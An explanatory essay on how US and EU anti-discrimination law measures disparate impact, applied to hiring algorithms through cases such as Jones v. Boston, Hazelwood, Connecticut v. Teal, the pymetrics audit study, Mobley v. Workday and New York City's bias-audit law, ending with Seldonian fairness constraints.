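From 1999 the Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Anyone who tested positive for cocaine and was not cleared by further checks had to choose between dismissal and rehabilitation with an unpaid suspension of 45 working days. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them fired officers, sued and denied using cocaine. Their experts argued that melanin makes cocaine bind more readily to hair, and that cosmetic treatments common among Black people make hair more likely to absorb traces of the drug from the surroundings. The department's experts replied that urine and blood tests show similar racial differences.

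The First Circuit reported the results for 1999 to 2006, with the standard deviations the department calculated. The last column gives the result of a plain z-test on the same counts.

| Year | Black: positive / tested | White: positive / tested | Standard deviations in the opinion | Plain z-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 15 / 521 | 10 / 1,491 | 3.43 | 3.92 |
| 2000 | 4 / 537 | 3 / 1,467 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
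| 2001 | 3 / 530 | 3 / 1,404 | 0.81 | 1.24 |
| 2002 | 15 / 532 | 4 / 1,375 | 4.41 | 4.99 |
| 2003 | 6 / 529 | 3 / 1,260 | 2.01 | 2.44 |
| 2004 | 4 / 522 | 4 / 1,260 | 1.92 | 1.29 |
| 2005 | 3 / 529 | 1 / 1,289 | 1.43 | 2.02 |
| 2006 | 5 / 522 | 2 / 1,289 | 1.95 | 2.49 |
| All years | 55 / 4,222 | 30 / 10,835 | 7.14 | 7.55 |

Three years exceed 1.96 standard deviations by the figures in the opinion, compared with five by the plain z-test. The department's figures closely match the results of an exact test converted into standard deviations, except for 2004, where 1.92 appears to be a misprint for 0.92. The exact test is the safer choice because there was only one positive result among white officers in 2005. Under either test, there is little doubt that the disparity over the eight years combined is statistically significant.

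The parties could describe the same gap as very small or very large. About 1.3 per cent of the Black officers' and cadets' tests were positive, compared with just under 0.3 per cent of the white officers' and cadets' tests. The difference was one percentage point, but the Black rate was nearly five times the white rate. The pass rates were 98.7 and 99.7 per cent, a ratio of 0.99. Califano and Kappelman (2012), writing on a law firm's blog, report that the trial judge found the Black pass rate to be at least 97 per cent of the white rate and refused to consider failure rates, because the four-fifths rule refers to selection. He ruled for the department without a trial.

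On appeal, the department argued that a statistically significant gap should not count unless it is also practically significant, meaning large enough to matter. The First Circuit agreed that a statistically significant gap can be tiny. If a coin came up tails in 50.1 per cent of a million flips, the departure from fairness would be statistically significant but would affect only one flip in a thousand. The judges also acknowledged legal reasons to consider size: the Uniform Guidelines mention practical significance, a barely perceptible gap is unlikely to conceal deliberate discrimination, and it is hard to be confident that any replacement would make the gap smaller.

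They still refused to require practical significance, because nobody could offer a measure of it that judges would apply predictably. They showed why the four-fifths rule could not serve as that measure. Suppose a force with about 500 Black and 1,200 white officers fires 90 Black officers and no white ones. The force satisfies the rule, since 82 per cent of the Black officers kept their jobs. If "selection" means selection for dismissal instead, the force would violate the rule by firing a single Black officer and no white ones. The rule also treats firing one Black employee out of nine the same as firing 100 out of 900, although the larger numbers are much better evidence that the practice will keep having the same effect.

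They would not have accepted any other single number either. They wrote that practical significance depends on the kind of harm as well as its frequency, and that labeling officers as drug users and ending their careers harms each person more than one component of a promotion exam does.

The First Circuit therefore held that plaintiffs with good evidence of statistical significance do not also have to prove practical significance. It thought employers already had enough protection. Small gaps reach significance only in large samples, which plaintiffs often lack. An employer can also defend the practice as a business necessity, and plaintiffs who then propose an alternative must show "with equal confidence" that it has a smaller impact.

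This last requirement is hard to meet. Suppose women at the national delivery company propose another screen, and a trial on a new group of 10,000 men and 10,000 women produces a gap of 0.5 points instead of 1.5. Because chance affects both gaps, the one-point improvement is only about 1.1 standard deviations. The women could therefore prove that the existing screen has an impact but not that theirs has less. Scoring the same applicants with both screens could give a more precise comparison. The plaintiffs do not have to meet this requirement if the employer has no business justification. The judges saw no reason to keep a practice without sufficient business need merely because it harms few people.

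The plaintiffs, who had sued in July 2005, had won only the first step, and the appeals court sent the rest of the case back. The legal news service Mealey's (2017) reported that when the case returned in December 2016, the department had shown that the hair test was job related and consistent with business necessity, but the court held that a fact finder could still conclude that another testing method would have met the department's needs with less impact on Black workers.

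### How large a gap the circuits require

Title VII sets no minimum size for a disparity. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court required statistical disparities to be "sufficiently substantial" to raise an inference of causation. Advocates of either practical or statistical significance can cite that phrase. "Substantial" suggests a large gap, but the Court said it required this to connect the practice with the result, and a small gap in a large sample can do that.

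The federal appeals courts have divided, and each one's rulings bind the trial courts in its region, or circuit. Tobia, relying on a catalogue by Elliott Ko, gives this count:

| Position on requiring practical significance | Circuits |
|---|---|
| Against | First, Third, Tenth |
| For | Second, Fourth, Fifth, Sixth, Ninth, Eleventh |
| No clear precedent | Seventh, Eighth, D.C. |

The Fifth Circuit has come closest to naming a numerical threshold. In *Moore v. Southwestern Bell* (1979), it held that a difference of 7.1 percentage points between Black and white candidates on employment exams did not establish a prima facie case. In *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993), it reasoned that if 7.1 points was too small, so was 4.5. About 95 per cent of the applicants in *Frazier* passed, so a small difference in pass rates could be a large relative difference in failure rates. The Second Circuit,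 in *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), found no disparate impact in a gap that was statistically significant but "of limited magnitude".

The Third Circuit took the opposite side in *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (2010). Amtrak required union members to spend a year in their current position before they could move into management. The trial court had thrown out a challenge to the requirement because the evidence lacked both statistical and practical significance. The appeals court considered it a close call but revived the suit. It also said that the four-fifths rule had been "not particularly persuasive" in earlier litigation.

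Some of the decisions don't fit the catalogue's categories well. It counts the Sixth Circuit's *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005) in favour of practical significance, but the court looked at a t-test and a z-score and found a promotion exam unlawful even though it satisfied the four-fifths rule. Memphis had hired a psychologist to design the exam to meet that rule. The catalogue lists the Seventh Circuit's *Bew v. City of Chicago* (2001) among the cases that leave the question unsettled. Tobia warns that the split may be narrower than the count suggests, because courts use "practical significance" to mean two different things.

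### Size and confidence

"Practical significance" can mean the size of the gap, which Tobia calls magnitude, or confidence, which is how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the practice causes any gap at all. If an employer with ten applicants hires two from one group and one from another, the ratio is poor, but numbers this small are weak evidence about the hiring practice. A judge who dismisses such evidence as lacking practical significance is making a point about confidence, so it would be a mistake to cite the decision as authority for a minimum gap.

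Tobia argues that confidence matters at every step of a disparate impact case, but magnitude matters only at the second. On this view, the law aims to remove every unnecessary barrier that falls more heavily on a protected group, however small the effect. Plaintiffs should therefore have to show that a gap exists, but not that it is large, and should be able to win with an alternative that reduces the gap by any amount. At the second step, the employer is asking to keep a practice that harms a group, so it should have to show that the practice contributes enough to the business to justify the harm.

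The weak point is the cost of the second step. Eissenstat (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, objects that after *Jones* employers may have to spend heavily to find out whether their practices cause even small deviations. She argues that courts should require practical significance from the start, defer more to the EEOC's guidelines and adopt a uniform 10 per cent rule. This would give employers some certainty, but it would also let them keep a useless test indefinitely as long as the disparity it caused stayed below the threshold.

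Tobia's position is easier to defend for the first step than for the third, because an employer with a sound reason for a screen can still justify it at the second step, whatever the size of the gap. But if any provable reduction in the gap is enough to defeat a justified screen at the third step, a very large employer may face repeated suits over refinements that would help almost nobody. The likely reply is that each alternative must also serve the employer's needs, so the cost of switching matters even if the size of the improvement does not.

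### Whether the test penalises large employers

$z$ depends on the gap in selection rates, but when those rates are fixed it also grows with the square root of the number of applicants in each group. At rates of 30 and 28.5 per cent, $z$ is 0.74 with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it passes 1.96 at roughly 7,100 of each. The local company, whose gap is more than six times as wide, would reach 1.96 with about 144 of each. Jacobs, Murphy and Silva (2013), whom Tobia cites, criticise this dependence on size in their article's subtitle, *Being Big Is Worse than Being Bad*.

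A partial reply is that a larger sample is better evidence. Nobody can be confident that the local company's next hundred applicants would show any gap, whereas the national company's gap would very probably persist. The totals also matter, because the national company selected 150 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate, and the local company only 10 fewer. The local company passes because a test on so few people has little power to detect a real gap, which is a reason to worry about small employers rather than to excuse large ones.

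A narrower form of the objection survives. A significance test checks only whether the gap is exactly zero, and almost no practice affects two groups identically, so with enough applicants nearly every employer would fail. Murphy and Jacobs have proposed combining significance tests with measures of the gap's size, or using a minimum-effect test, in which the null hypothesis is that the gap is no larger than some tolerated amount. If the law tolerated one percentage point, the national company's gap of 1.5 points would be about 0.8 of a standard deviation over the limit, and the test would not count against it. This solves the statistical problem, but someone has to choose the tolerated amount, and the First Circuit thought courts could not do that in a principled way.

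### What a p-value can prove

In a civil case, plaintiffs must usually show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. A p-value is the probability of seeing a disparity at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work. A p-value of 0.05 therefore does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the employer discriminated. Courts have encouraged this misreading. The First Circuit quotes a Seventh Circuit opinion in which two standard deviations mean a probability of less than 5 per cent "that the disparity is due to chance".

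A p-value is calculated by assuming that chance alone produced the observed gap. To find the probability that this assumption is true, one also has to know how common real disparities are and how often the test detects them.

If 100 of 1,000 employers use a practice with a real disparity, and a test detects half of those, it will flag 50 of them. It will also flag about 45 of the other 900, because 5 per cent of employers with no real disparity will cross the threshold by chance. About 47 per cent of the 95 significant results will then be due to chance, although every one has a p-value below 0.05. If 500 of the 1,000 employers had a real disparity, the share due to chance would be about 9 per cent.

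The error can also hurt plaintiffs. The local company's results are about 3.8 times as probable if its true selection rates are 30 and 20 per cent as they are if both are 25 per cent. A judge who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of a real gap at 79 per cent, well over one half, even though the result is not significant. This calculation favours the plaintiffs because it uses the pair of rates that best fits the data, but it shows that a significance threshold differs from the civil standard of proof.

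Ruling out chance would not prove discrimination. The D.C. Circuit listed three possible causes of a gap: unlawful bias, a legitimate reason and chance. A significance test addresses only chance. For disparate treatment claims, which made up most of *Palmer*, the court still has to infer a motive. The p-value is better suited to the first step of a disparate impact case, where a significant gap only requires the employer to justify the practice. Even there, Tobia relies on the American Statistical Association's advice that no legal decision should rest solely on whether a p-value passes a cutoff.

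### European law without a number

European Union law sets no threshold for statistical or practical significance. Its equality directives define indirect discrimination as a neutral rule that would put people with a protected characteristic at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell find in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that the European Court of Justice has never fixed how large the disadvantage must be. Judges decide from the context, sometimes with little or no statistical evidence.

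In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the court considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met this condition. The court thought that these figures did not, at first sight, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men met it, but added that a smaller gap might suffice if it persisted over a long period. The women's rate was 0.89 times the men's, so the rule would have passed the four-fifths test, although in a national workforce the gap could hardly be due to chance.

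Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell think this flexibility is worth keeping, and recommend that developers report a standard statistic and let courts judge it. European judges can then weigh a persistent small gap against a brief large one, but a developer has no figure to aim for before a case arises. American law has more figures, but they conflict with each other.

### Settings the programmer has to choose

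A developer who wants to build the courts' significance test into a model might require that

$$\left|SR_M - SR_W\right| \;\le\; 1.96 \sqrt{\overline{SR}\,(1-\overline{SR})\left(\tfrac{1}{n_M}+\tfrac{1}{n_W}\right)} .$$

The right-hand side shrinks as the data grow. At the overall selection rates in the example, the constraint permits a gap of 12 percentage points with 100 people in each group and 1.3 points with 10,000. A developer could therefore make a failing model pass by testing it on fewer people, so the constraint discourages developers from collecting the additional data that a plaintiff would want.

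The formula also contains choices that look like technical defaults. It uses the z-test, though the court in *Palmer* took no position on which test to use. It uses two tails, which that court preferred but did not require. The First Circuit declined to discuss the number of tails because the parties had not raised the issue. The 5 per cent level is the usual one, but the First Circuit accepted it only because Boston did not object, and *Castaneda* would allow a much stricter level. The formula also sets no minimum gap. The table shows how the results for the two delivery companies change with these settings.

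| Rule | Local company (30% and 20% of 100) | National company (30% and 28.5% of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| z-test, two tails, 5% level | Passes | Fails |
| z-test, one tail, 10% level | Fails | Fails |
| z-test, two tails, 1% level | Passes | Passes |
| z-test, two tails, 5% level, and a gap above 5 points | Passes | Passes |

Every combination of results is possible, and a lawyer could find some support for each setting. A developer can adopt and disclose conventional values for the significance level, the number of tails and the test, but there is no conventional value for the minimum gap. If the national company uses one model in Boston and Dallas, a statistically significant gap of any size is enough for a prima facie case in Boston, but the Fifth Circuit, which covers Dallas, has held that a gap of 7.1 percentage points is too small.

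## Which applicants and which decisions are counted

Calculating a selection rate requires deciding who belongs in the applicant pool and which decision counts as selection. Lawyers contest both choices because either can make a disparity appear or disappear.

### One school district, two labour markets

The Hazelwood School District, in the suburbs of St. Louis, Missouri, hired its first Black teacher in 1969. By the 1973 school year, 22 of its 1,231 teachers were Black. The federal government sued, and much of the argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) was about whom to compare the district's teachers with.

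The trial judge compared Hazelwood's teachers with its pupils, about 2 per cent of whom were Black, and saw nothing wrong. The Supreme Court said the proper comparison was with qualified teachers in the labour market. The appeals court had used the labour market, but it had counted the whole teaching staff, many of whom were hired before Title VII began to cover public employers in March 1972. In the two school years from 1972 to 1974, Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black.

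In the 1970 census, 15.4 per cent of teachers in the city of St. Louis and the surrounding county were Black, compared with 5.7 per cent in the county alone. Hazelwood argued that including the city distorted the comparison because the city tried to keep its own teaching staff half Black. The standard deviation formula from *Castaneda* gives very different results for the two pools.

| Pool | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires among 405 | Standard deviation | Shortfall (15 hired) |
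|---|---|---|---|---|
| County without the city | 5.7% | 23.1 | 4.7 | 1.7 standard deviations |
| County and city | 15.4% | 62.4 | 7.3 | 6.5 standard deviations |

The opinion describes one shortfall only as less than two standard deviations and the other only as more than six. The smaller shortfall is sensitive to the makeup of the pool, and would have passed 1.96 standard deviations if just over 6 per cent of the teachers in the pool had been Black.

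The justices sent the case back without choosing a pool. They left questions that a formula cannot answer, such as whether the city's policy had drawn away teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood, and whether Black teachers in the city would have preferred jobs elsewhere. They also accepted that the right figure might lie between 5.7 and 15.4 per cent. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the government had already proved its case. About a third of Hazelwood's new teachers lived in the city, so he saw no reason to exclude it from the pool. Even against the smaller pool, he wrote, a shortfall of eight teachers was some evidence of discrimination and did not support the district's defence.

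The government had accused Hazelwood of deliberate discrimination, so this was a disparate treatment case. A plaintiff who alleges disparate impact also has to define a pool and can run into the same dispute.

Hazelwood wanted the courts to look at the people who had applied. The justices agreed that reliable figures on applicants would be very relevant, but the parties disagreed about whether the records showed how many applicants were Black. Hiring software produces better records, so a developer will usually use the applicants as the pool. That can still be the wrong pool, because it depends on where the employer recruits. In the early 1960s, Hazelwood's recruiters concentrated on predominantly white colleges and never visited a predominantly Black one in St. Louis itself. A district that recruits like this could treat every applicant equally and still hire very few Black teachers.

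### Hiring is not a lottery

Meier, Sacks and Zabell (1984), in *What Happened in Hazelwood*, object to the formula as well as the pool. The formula treats each hire as an independent random draw from the whole labour market, and no employer hires that way. Teachers decide where to apply, and they differ in experience and qualifications. A shortfall of 6.5 standard deviations shows that Hazelwood did not hire teachers at random, which was already known. Race is only one possible reason for the shortfall.

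Treating results as independent when they are not can make a gap between groups look more statistically significant than it is. In one example, 40 of 100 people in one group succeed and 60 of 100 in another, a gap of 2.83 standard deviations if the results are independent. If people instead succeed or fail together in clusters of four, each group supplies only 25 independent results, and the gap is 1.41 standard deviations. Hiring software can produce such clusters when one model gives the same person the same score for four jobs, so that person's four rejections should not be counted as independent results.

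A larger sample does not help if it is a poor match for the population. Meier, Sacks and Zabell cite the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which collected 2.4 million replies and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election by 57 to 43 per cent, but he won by 62 to 38.

They conclude that plaintiffs should have to show both a statistically significant gap and an impact ratio below 0.8. By their account, the four-fifths rule grew out of a California regulation that required both, but officials in the field had trouble performing the significance tests and came to rely on them much less. Kaye (1990), in *Improving Legal Statistics*, doubts that the 5 per cent level should be a prerequisite. A court could instead weigh the p-value, whatever it is, with the plaintiff's other evidence.

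The joint test protects employers from suits over tiny gaps, but it would not have settled *Hazelwood*. If we use labour market shares in place of applicant numbers, the district hired Black teachers at about 0.64 times the rate of other teachers when the pool excludes the city, and 0.21 times when it includes it. Both ratios are below the 0.8 threshold, so the result would still depend on whether the city belonged in the pool.

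### Connecticut v. Teal

Most employers choose people in several steps, and a group can do badly at one step and well at the next. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of Connecticut's Department of Income Maintenance had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years when they failed a written test they had to pass to keep the position. Connecticut's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court how many Black and white candidates passed. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the candidates who had passed, according to the opinion in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), reproduced by FindLaw.

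| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42%) | 35 of 206 (17%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the test | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

Connecticut argued that the last row was a complete defence because Black candidates came out ahead at the "bottom line", whatever the test had done. The Supreme Court rejected this argument five to four. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII protects individuals, and that an employer cannot answer a person who failed an unjustified test by pointing to others of the same race who won promotion. Connecticut could still defend the test by showing that it measured skills the job required.

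Justice Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so plaintiffs who use group figures to prove their case should have to accept group figures as a defense. His point about proof is fair, but the later promotions did not help the four women who had failed the test. If the test was a good one, the state would also have lost little by having to justify it.

The Uniform Guidelines had been more lenient. The agencies would not usually act against one component of a selection process if the whole process had no adverse impact. The agencies described this as enforcement discretion and left the legal question open. A developer who treated that policy as the law would wrongly measure adverse impact only for the whole process and could miss it in a component.

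Suppose the delivery company's model screens 200 men and 200 women and sends 100 men and 60 women to interviews. The interviewers then hire 15 men and 15 women. The final hiring rates are equal, but the model's impact ratio is 0.60, and under *Teal* the women it rejected can challenge it. If the interviewers favoured women to even out the numbers, the company might also face a disparate treatment claim from the men.

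Equal selection rates at the screening stage do not guarantee equal rates at later stages. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the model advances 100 of each, and the interviewers hire 20 men and 10 women, the developer can report a ratio of 1 between women's and men's selection rates, while the employer's ratio is 0.50.

*Teal* is harder to apply when no applicant fails outright. Powell suggested that the bottom-line defence would survive where an employer combines several measures and none is a pass-fail barrier. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets plaintiffs challenge a whole decision-making process as one practice if they can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Employers usually decide how a score is used. If recruiters treat it as one consideration among many, the relevant figures may therefore be the final hires, whereas a strict cutoff makes the score a practice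 of its own.

### A vendor's positions, one at a time

A vendor that serves many employers also has to decide whether to combine them in the count. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies four years of records from pymetrics, the company behind the audit-AI toolkit. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics fits a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees play from how random people in its database play. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and employers typically reject the rest.

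Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the positions and found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny. The pooled figures in the new study look similar. The models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.90.

Bommasani and colleagues then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group only if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test gave at least 1.96 standard deviations.

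| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction for many tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended those applicants at the rate of the most-selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications.

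The last column of the table allows for the fact that anyone who runs hundreds of tests will find some significant gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05 .$$

It then treats only the $k$ smallest p-values as significant, which is meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 per cent. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.20. An ordinary 5 per cent test flags the first four. The procedure compares them in order with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and flags only the first three.

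The correction suits a researcher who wants to know how many of a vendor's positions have a problem. It suits a woman less well if she applied for the position with a p-value of 0.045 and sues over that position alone. The vendor's four other clients do not weaken her evidence. But if her lawyers searched hundreds of positions for the worst one, the uncorrected p-value would overstate their case. Bommasani and colleagues say the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. That argument is weak if the agency chooses employers because their figures are bad, since it would then select chance results as well as real ones.

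Their case against pooling is stronger. If a vendor's models recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the combined rates for men and women could be equal even though the recommendations for each position were discriminatory. The Uniform Guidelines also call for employers to assess impact job by job.

Pooling can create a disparity as well as hide one, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose an employer selects 80 per cent of applicants for one job and 20 per cent for another, with no difference between men and women in either. If 80 of 100 men apply for the first job and 80 of 100 women apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the combined rates are 68 per cent for men and 32 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.47.

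Separate tests divide the data, leaving fewer people in each test. More than half of the 1,746 positions do not appear in the results for Black applicants. About 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race, and Bommasani and colleagues expect that this led them to undercount the adverse impact.

Their figures are not a count of legal violations. Many of the applicants lived outside the United States, and the researchers could not tell whether the models predicted good performance or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

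### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). Those employers were Workday's customers, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue the vendor. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that delegate screening to it. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim.

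In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss further claims in the case, including disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sellers, 2026: *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this "odd", since it would seem to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country.

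These rulings let the claims proceed without deciding whether Workday's tools have a disparate impact or how to measure it. But a vendor can no longer assume that only its customers will face claims over a model.

A claim against a vendor can address harm that a test of one employer would miss. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, the models rejected 4 per cent for all ten, which is more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions were independent. Some employers shared a model. An applicant rejected for all ten has little to gain from suing ten employers separately, each with a small pool of applicants.

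But plaintiffs cannot prove the claim by adding up all the applicants, because pooling them is misleading. A standard alternative, the Mantel–Haenszel test, combines the evidence without merging the pools. For each position, it calculates how many women the model would be expected to select if sex made no difference, then adds up how far the actual selections fall short.

The small firm that selected 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women had a p-value of 1. With equal treatment it would select 2.5 women on average, so its shortfall is 0.5. If 16 employers using the same software all had these results, the total shortfall would be eight women, or about 2.0 standard deviations, which is statistically significant even though no single employer's result is.

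The method would still miss the doctors and nurses, because gaps that favour women in some positions cancel gaps that favour men in others. It also treats the applicants as independent, which they are not if the same people keep applying. Workday could answer that its customers set up the software differently, in which case there may be no single practice to challenge.

### New York City's bias audits

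New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to obtain an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, and publish a summary of the results. The city's rules tell the auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool selects people, the auditor uses each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor replaces that rate with the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample:

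$$IR_g = \frac{\text{share of } g \text{ scoring above the median}}{\max_k \left(\text{share of } k \text{ scoring above the median}\right)} .$$

The law sets no pass mark and requires no significance test. It also does not require ratios by age or disability, so an audit would not cover some of Mobley's main claims. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

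The median makes scores comparable between tools, but it may be far from the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose that in the earlier example of 200 men and 200 women, 107 men and 93 women score above the median. The audited ratio would be 0.87. If the employer interviews only people who score above 0.8, and 30 men and 18 women do, the ratio for interviews would be 0.60.

An audit can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's sample calculation appears to pool all of this data, which hides differences between positions and employers. An audit of the pymetrics records done this way would have reported a ratio of about 0.90 for Black applicants, without reporting any of the 82 positions. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers have discretion over whether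 it covers them.

### From the developer's data to the next applicants

A developer can test a model on data from the right position, at the right cutoff, and still learn little about the people who will apply next. A group's selection rate depends on the model and on who is in the group:

$$SR_g = \sum_x P_g(x)\, h(x) .$$

Here $P_g(x)$ is the share of group $g$ with features $x$. The developer controls only $h(x)$, the share of people with those features whom the model selects.

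Suppose the delivery company buys a model that selects 70 per cent of people with dispatching experience and 30 per cent of people without it, whatever their sex. In the developer's data, half the men and half the women have experience, so the model selects 50 per cent of each group and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. In the company's city, 60 per cent of male applicants but only 20 per cent of female applicants have experience. There, the same model selects 54 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, and the ratio is 0.70. The ratio differs because experience is distributed differently among the company's applicants, so a larger version of the developer's dataset would still have given a ratio of 1.

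Recruiting more widely can also lower a group's pass rate. Meier, Sacks and Zabell describe a campaign by the Washington, D.C., police department that urged Black people to take its qualifying test even if they doubted they would pass. The Black pass rate fell. Under a constraint on the pass rate, the campaign would have counted against the department, although it gave more Black applicants a chance at the job.

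The pymetrics results suggest that the problem occurs in practice. The company says it tries to remove adverse impact from every model before release, and outside researchers whom it funded confirmed that the seven models they inspected had a constraint for this purpose. Yet about one in ten of the positions in the later study had adverse impact on Black applicants. Nobody has established why, but the applicants may have differed from the people in the developer's data, or the checks before release may have been too weak for some models.

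### Choosing a favourable pool

A developer who knows how much the result depends on the pool can exploit this, most simply by trying several datasets and reporting the best result. If a model is close enough to the limit to pass on half of the datasets a developer might reasonably use, it has a 97 per cent chance of passing on at least one of five independent datasets. Each test can be honest, but a reader who sees only the one that passed cannot know about the others.

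An employer can also change the pool through advertising. If a model selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.67. If 30 more men then apply and the model rejects all of them, the men's selection rate drops to 46 per cent and the ratio rises to 0.87, even though the model selects the same 60 men and 40 women. The employer can also merge positions, which can hide a gap, or split them, which can leave each with too few applicants to test.

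Some of this is easy to prevent. An auditor can require the developer to commit to a dataset, a cutoff and a definition of each position before anyone sees the results, and can repeat the test on the employer's real applicants. A model that always gives the same score to the same inputs can also be tested on people who never applied for the job, which was never possible with Hazelwood's school principals. At the request of Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models to see how they would have fared elsewhere. An auditor with similar access could test a model on pools that the developer did not choose.

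Raghavan and Kim argue that regulators should use the extra information available at this stage, because much of it can't be obtained once a dispute reaches court. This information would show how sensitive a model's ratio is to the mix of applicants, but someone would still have to judge which mixes are realistic. Some methods for fitting models allow for a shift in the population if the developer can say in advance what kind of shift to expect.

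## A constraint with a confidence guarantee

A model can meet a constraint by luck on the developer's data and violate it among later applicants, even ones from the same pool. No finite amount of data rules this out, but a developer can limit how often it happens. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) proposed a general method for doing so in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. They named the resulting algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

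The method needs a measure $g$ that is positive when a model violates the constraint and zero or negative when it complies. If $D$ is the data and $a(D)$ is the model that the algorithm $a$ returns, a Seldonian algorithm satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $g$ depends on the model's true selection rates in the population from which the data were drawn, and nobody observes those rates. With $\delta = 0.05$, if a developer reran the algorithm many times on fresh data, at most 5 per cent of the runs would produce a model that violates the constraint.

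The 5 per cent applies to the algorithm, not to any particular model, since a finished model either violates the constraint or doesn't, as Thomas and colleagues point out. $\delta$ doesn't limit the share of violations among the models that developers receive, because that share also depends on how many candidates violate the constraint. Similarly, the share of significant results that are due to chance depends on how common real disparities are. If nine in ten candidates violate the constraint and the algorithm returns half of those that comply, up to 47 per cent of the returned models could violate it.

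The guarantee also applies to each run separately, so a vendor that fitted 1,746 models, one for each position in the pymetrics records, could expect as many as 87 of them to violate the constraint at $\delta = 0.05$.

### The four-fifths rule without a ratio

For the four-fifths rule, whose threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines, the measure is

$$g = 0.8\,SR_A - SR_B .$$

If group A is men and 50 per cent of them pass, $g$ is zero when 40 per cent of women pass, $-0.05$ when 45 per cent pass and $+0.05$ when 35 per cent pass. Requiring $g \le 0$ is the same as requiring a ratio of at least 0.8, as long as some men pass.

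The linear form is easier to bound because it is an average. One randomly chosen man and one randomly chosen woman give an unbiased but very noisy estimate of $g$, and averaging over many such pairs reduces the noise. A ratio of two sample rates is not an average, and it can change sharply when few people pass. If 2 of 100 men and 1 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 0.5. If one more woman passes, the ratio rises to 1, while $g$ changes by only 0.01. If no men pass, the ratio is undefined.

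A developer can still bound a ratio by bounding each rate separately and combining the worst cases, but that usually gives a looser bound. Seldonian ML, the website for the software that grew out of this research, shows how to write the constraint as a ratio.

### A model or no model

A typical Seldonian algorithm works in four steps.

1. It splits the data at random. Thomas and colleagues use 20 per cent to choose a model and hold back 80 per cent to test it.
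2. It searches the smaller part for the most accurate model that it predicts will pass the test. For this prediction it uses a wider margin of error than the test will, because a model that barely passes on one part of the data will often fail on the other.
3. It applies this one candidate to the held-out people and calculates an upper confidence bound on $g$, which is a number that the true $g$ exceeds with probability at most $\delta$.
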